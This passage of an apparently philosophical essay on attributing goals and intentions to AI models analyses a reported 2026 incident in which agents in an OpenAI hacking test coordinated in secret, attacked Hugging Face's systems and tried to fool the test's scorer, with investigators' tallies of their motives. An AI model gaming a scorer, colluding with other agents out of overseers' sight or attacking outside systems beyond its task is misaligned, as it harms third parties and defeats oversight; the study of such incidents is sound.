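Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that sycophancy seems more like a behavioural disposition or character trait than a concept, since someone can be a sycophant without having that concept. Such a trait is closer to an evaluative attitude, but it is unclear what the model would be favouring. It might favour the user's approval, or it might have a habit of agreeing. If it favoured approval, it should stop agreeing with a user who says she can't stand flattery.

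We could also ask a model directly what it prefers. Suppose we ask the model that controls the robot to choose between arriving two minutes late and interrupting a meeting, then between interrupting a meeting and waking somebody up, and so on through hundreds of pairs. If its answers were consistent enough, we could represent them with a utility function.

The coherence test that Herrmann and Levinstein apply to beliefs is useful here too. If the model always picks whichever option we mention first, its answers depend on the order of the options, not on anything about meetings. If it gives the same answer however we phrase the question, we learn more, but it may only be predicting what a considerate person would say. We would still have to watch it deliver a parcel down the corridor. If it disfavours disturbing people, it should give that the same weight when it chooses a route, when it decides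 when to knock, and on errands we never asked about.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

The agents with the unreliable memories were also studied in an attempt to work out what they wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a test of hacking skills to tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

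Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes as it reasons before acting. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

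They used other AI agents to classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or access | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
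| To help other agents | 21 |

Since nearly all the agents had both of the first two reasons, these counts don't show which mattered more. In a second classification, the scorer came first for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records came first for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The agents' main aim is therefore less certain than their interest in the scorer.

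The best-supported attribution is the agents' false belief that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any answer reached in a forbidden way. The scorer made no such check, and answers the agents already knew how to produce could have passed. The belief appears in their reasoning and messages, and it also explains why they kept working for days, which would have been pointless if they had known there was no check.

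The evidence also supports attributing to many of the agents the goal of getting a passing score. Some tasks were impossible to do in the permitted way, and agents given one of these usually looked for another way to pass. They kept the goal but changed the means, as John did when he found no soda and drank water. They also tried several quite different ways to mislead the scorer, as one would expect if each was an attempt to pass.

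To test this, an investigator could guarantee such an agent a passing score and see whether it stopped. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after they failed to find anything useful about the scorer. The drop could mean that the attack was only a means to an end, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which could also explain it.

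A passing score for itself can't have been each agent's only goal, because some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the others. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, which made the sacrifice smaller. One agent that was about to submit its work removed an experiment it had set up because it estimated that the experiment might help in under 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance or more of ruining the agent's own result.

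There is good evidence of intentions too. Agents divided up the work, announced what they would do next, and often waited when another agent asked them to. One had promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. When another agent told it to keep its promise, it decided to do so, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. The promise was a social commitment, and the agent's reluctance shows that its own intention had weakened while the promise still stood.

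Many of the agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. They could still have intended the attack, since an intention can begin as a very incomplete plan, but it is harder to say which goal the intention served.

Chains of thought are imperfect evidence for all these attributions. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that models often misstate the reasons for their answers. Here the agents' actions support what they wrote, since by 10 July most of their messages were about ways to fool the scorer. Another weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

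The case for a standing disposition is weaker. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help other agents, and they noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But one researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This training might explain the behavior, but they didn't look into it. The 700 agents also don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all of them had the same weights. If the disposition is in the weights, Wijk and colleagues were mostly seeing one model respond many times to one situation.

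An evaluative attitude should also appear in other situations. The investigation did not cover whether this behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but researchers said the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. This suggests a lasting tendency, though it could be a habit of looking for other agents rather than a concern for their success.

The agents' attitude to breaking the rules is also hard to classify. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent resembles the robot that stores the sentence "disturbing people is bad" and goes on interrupting meetings. But such thoughts sometimes did affect what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher,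 which the proposing agent then dropped. Some agents may have had a slight aversion to breaking the rules that changed their behaviour when little was at stake but was outweighed by almost anything else. Testing this would require giving the same model other tasks in which following the rules hindered it more or less than it did here.
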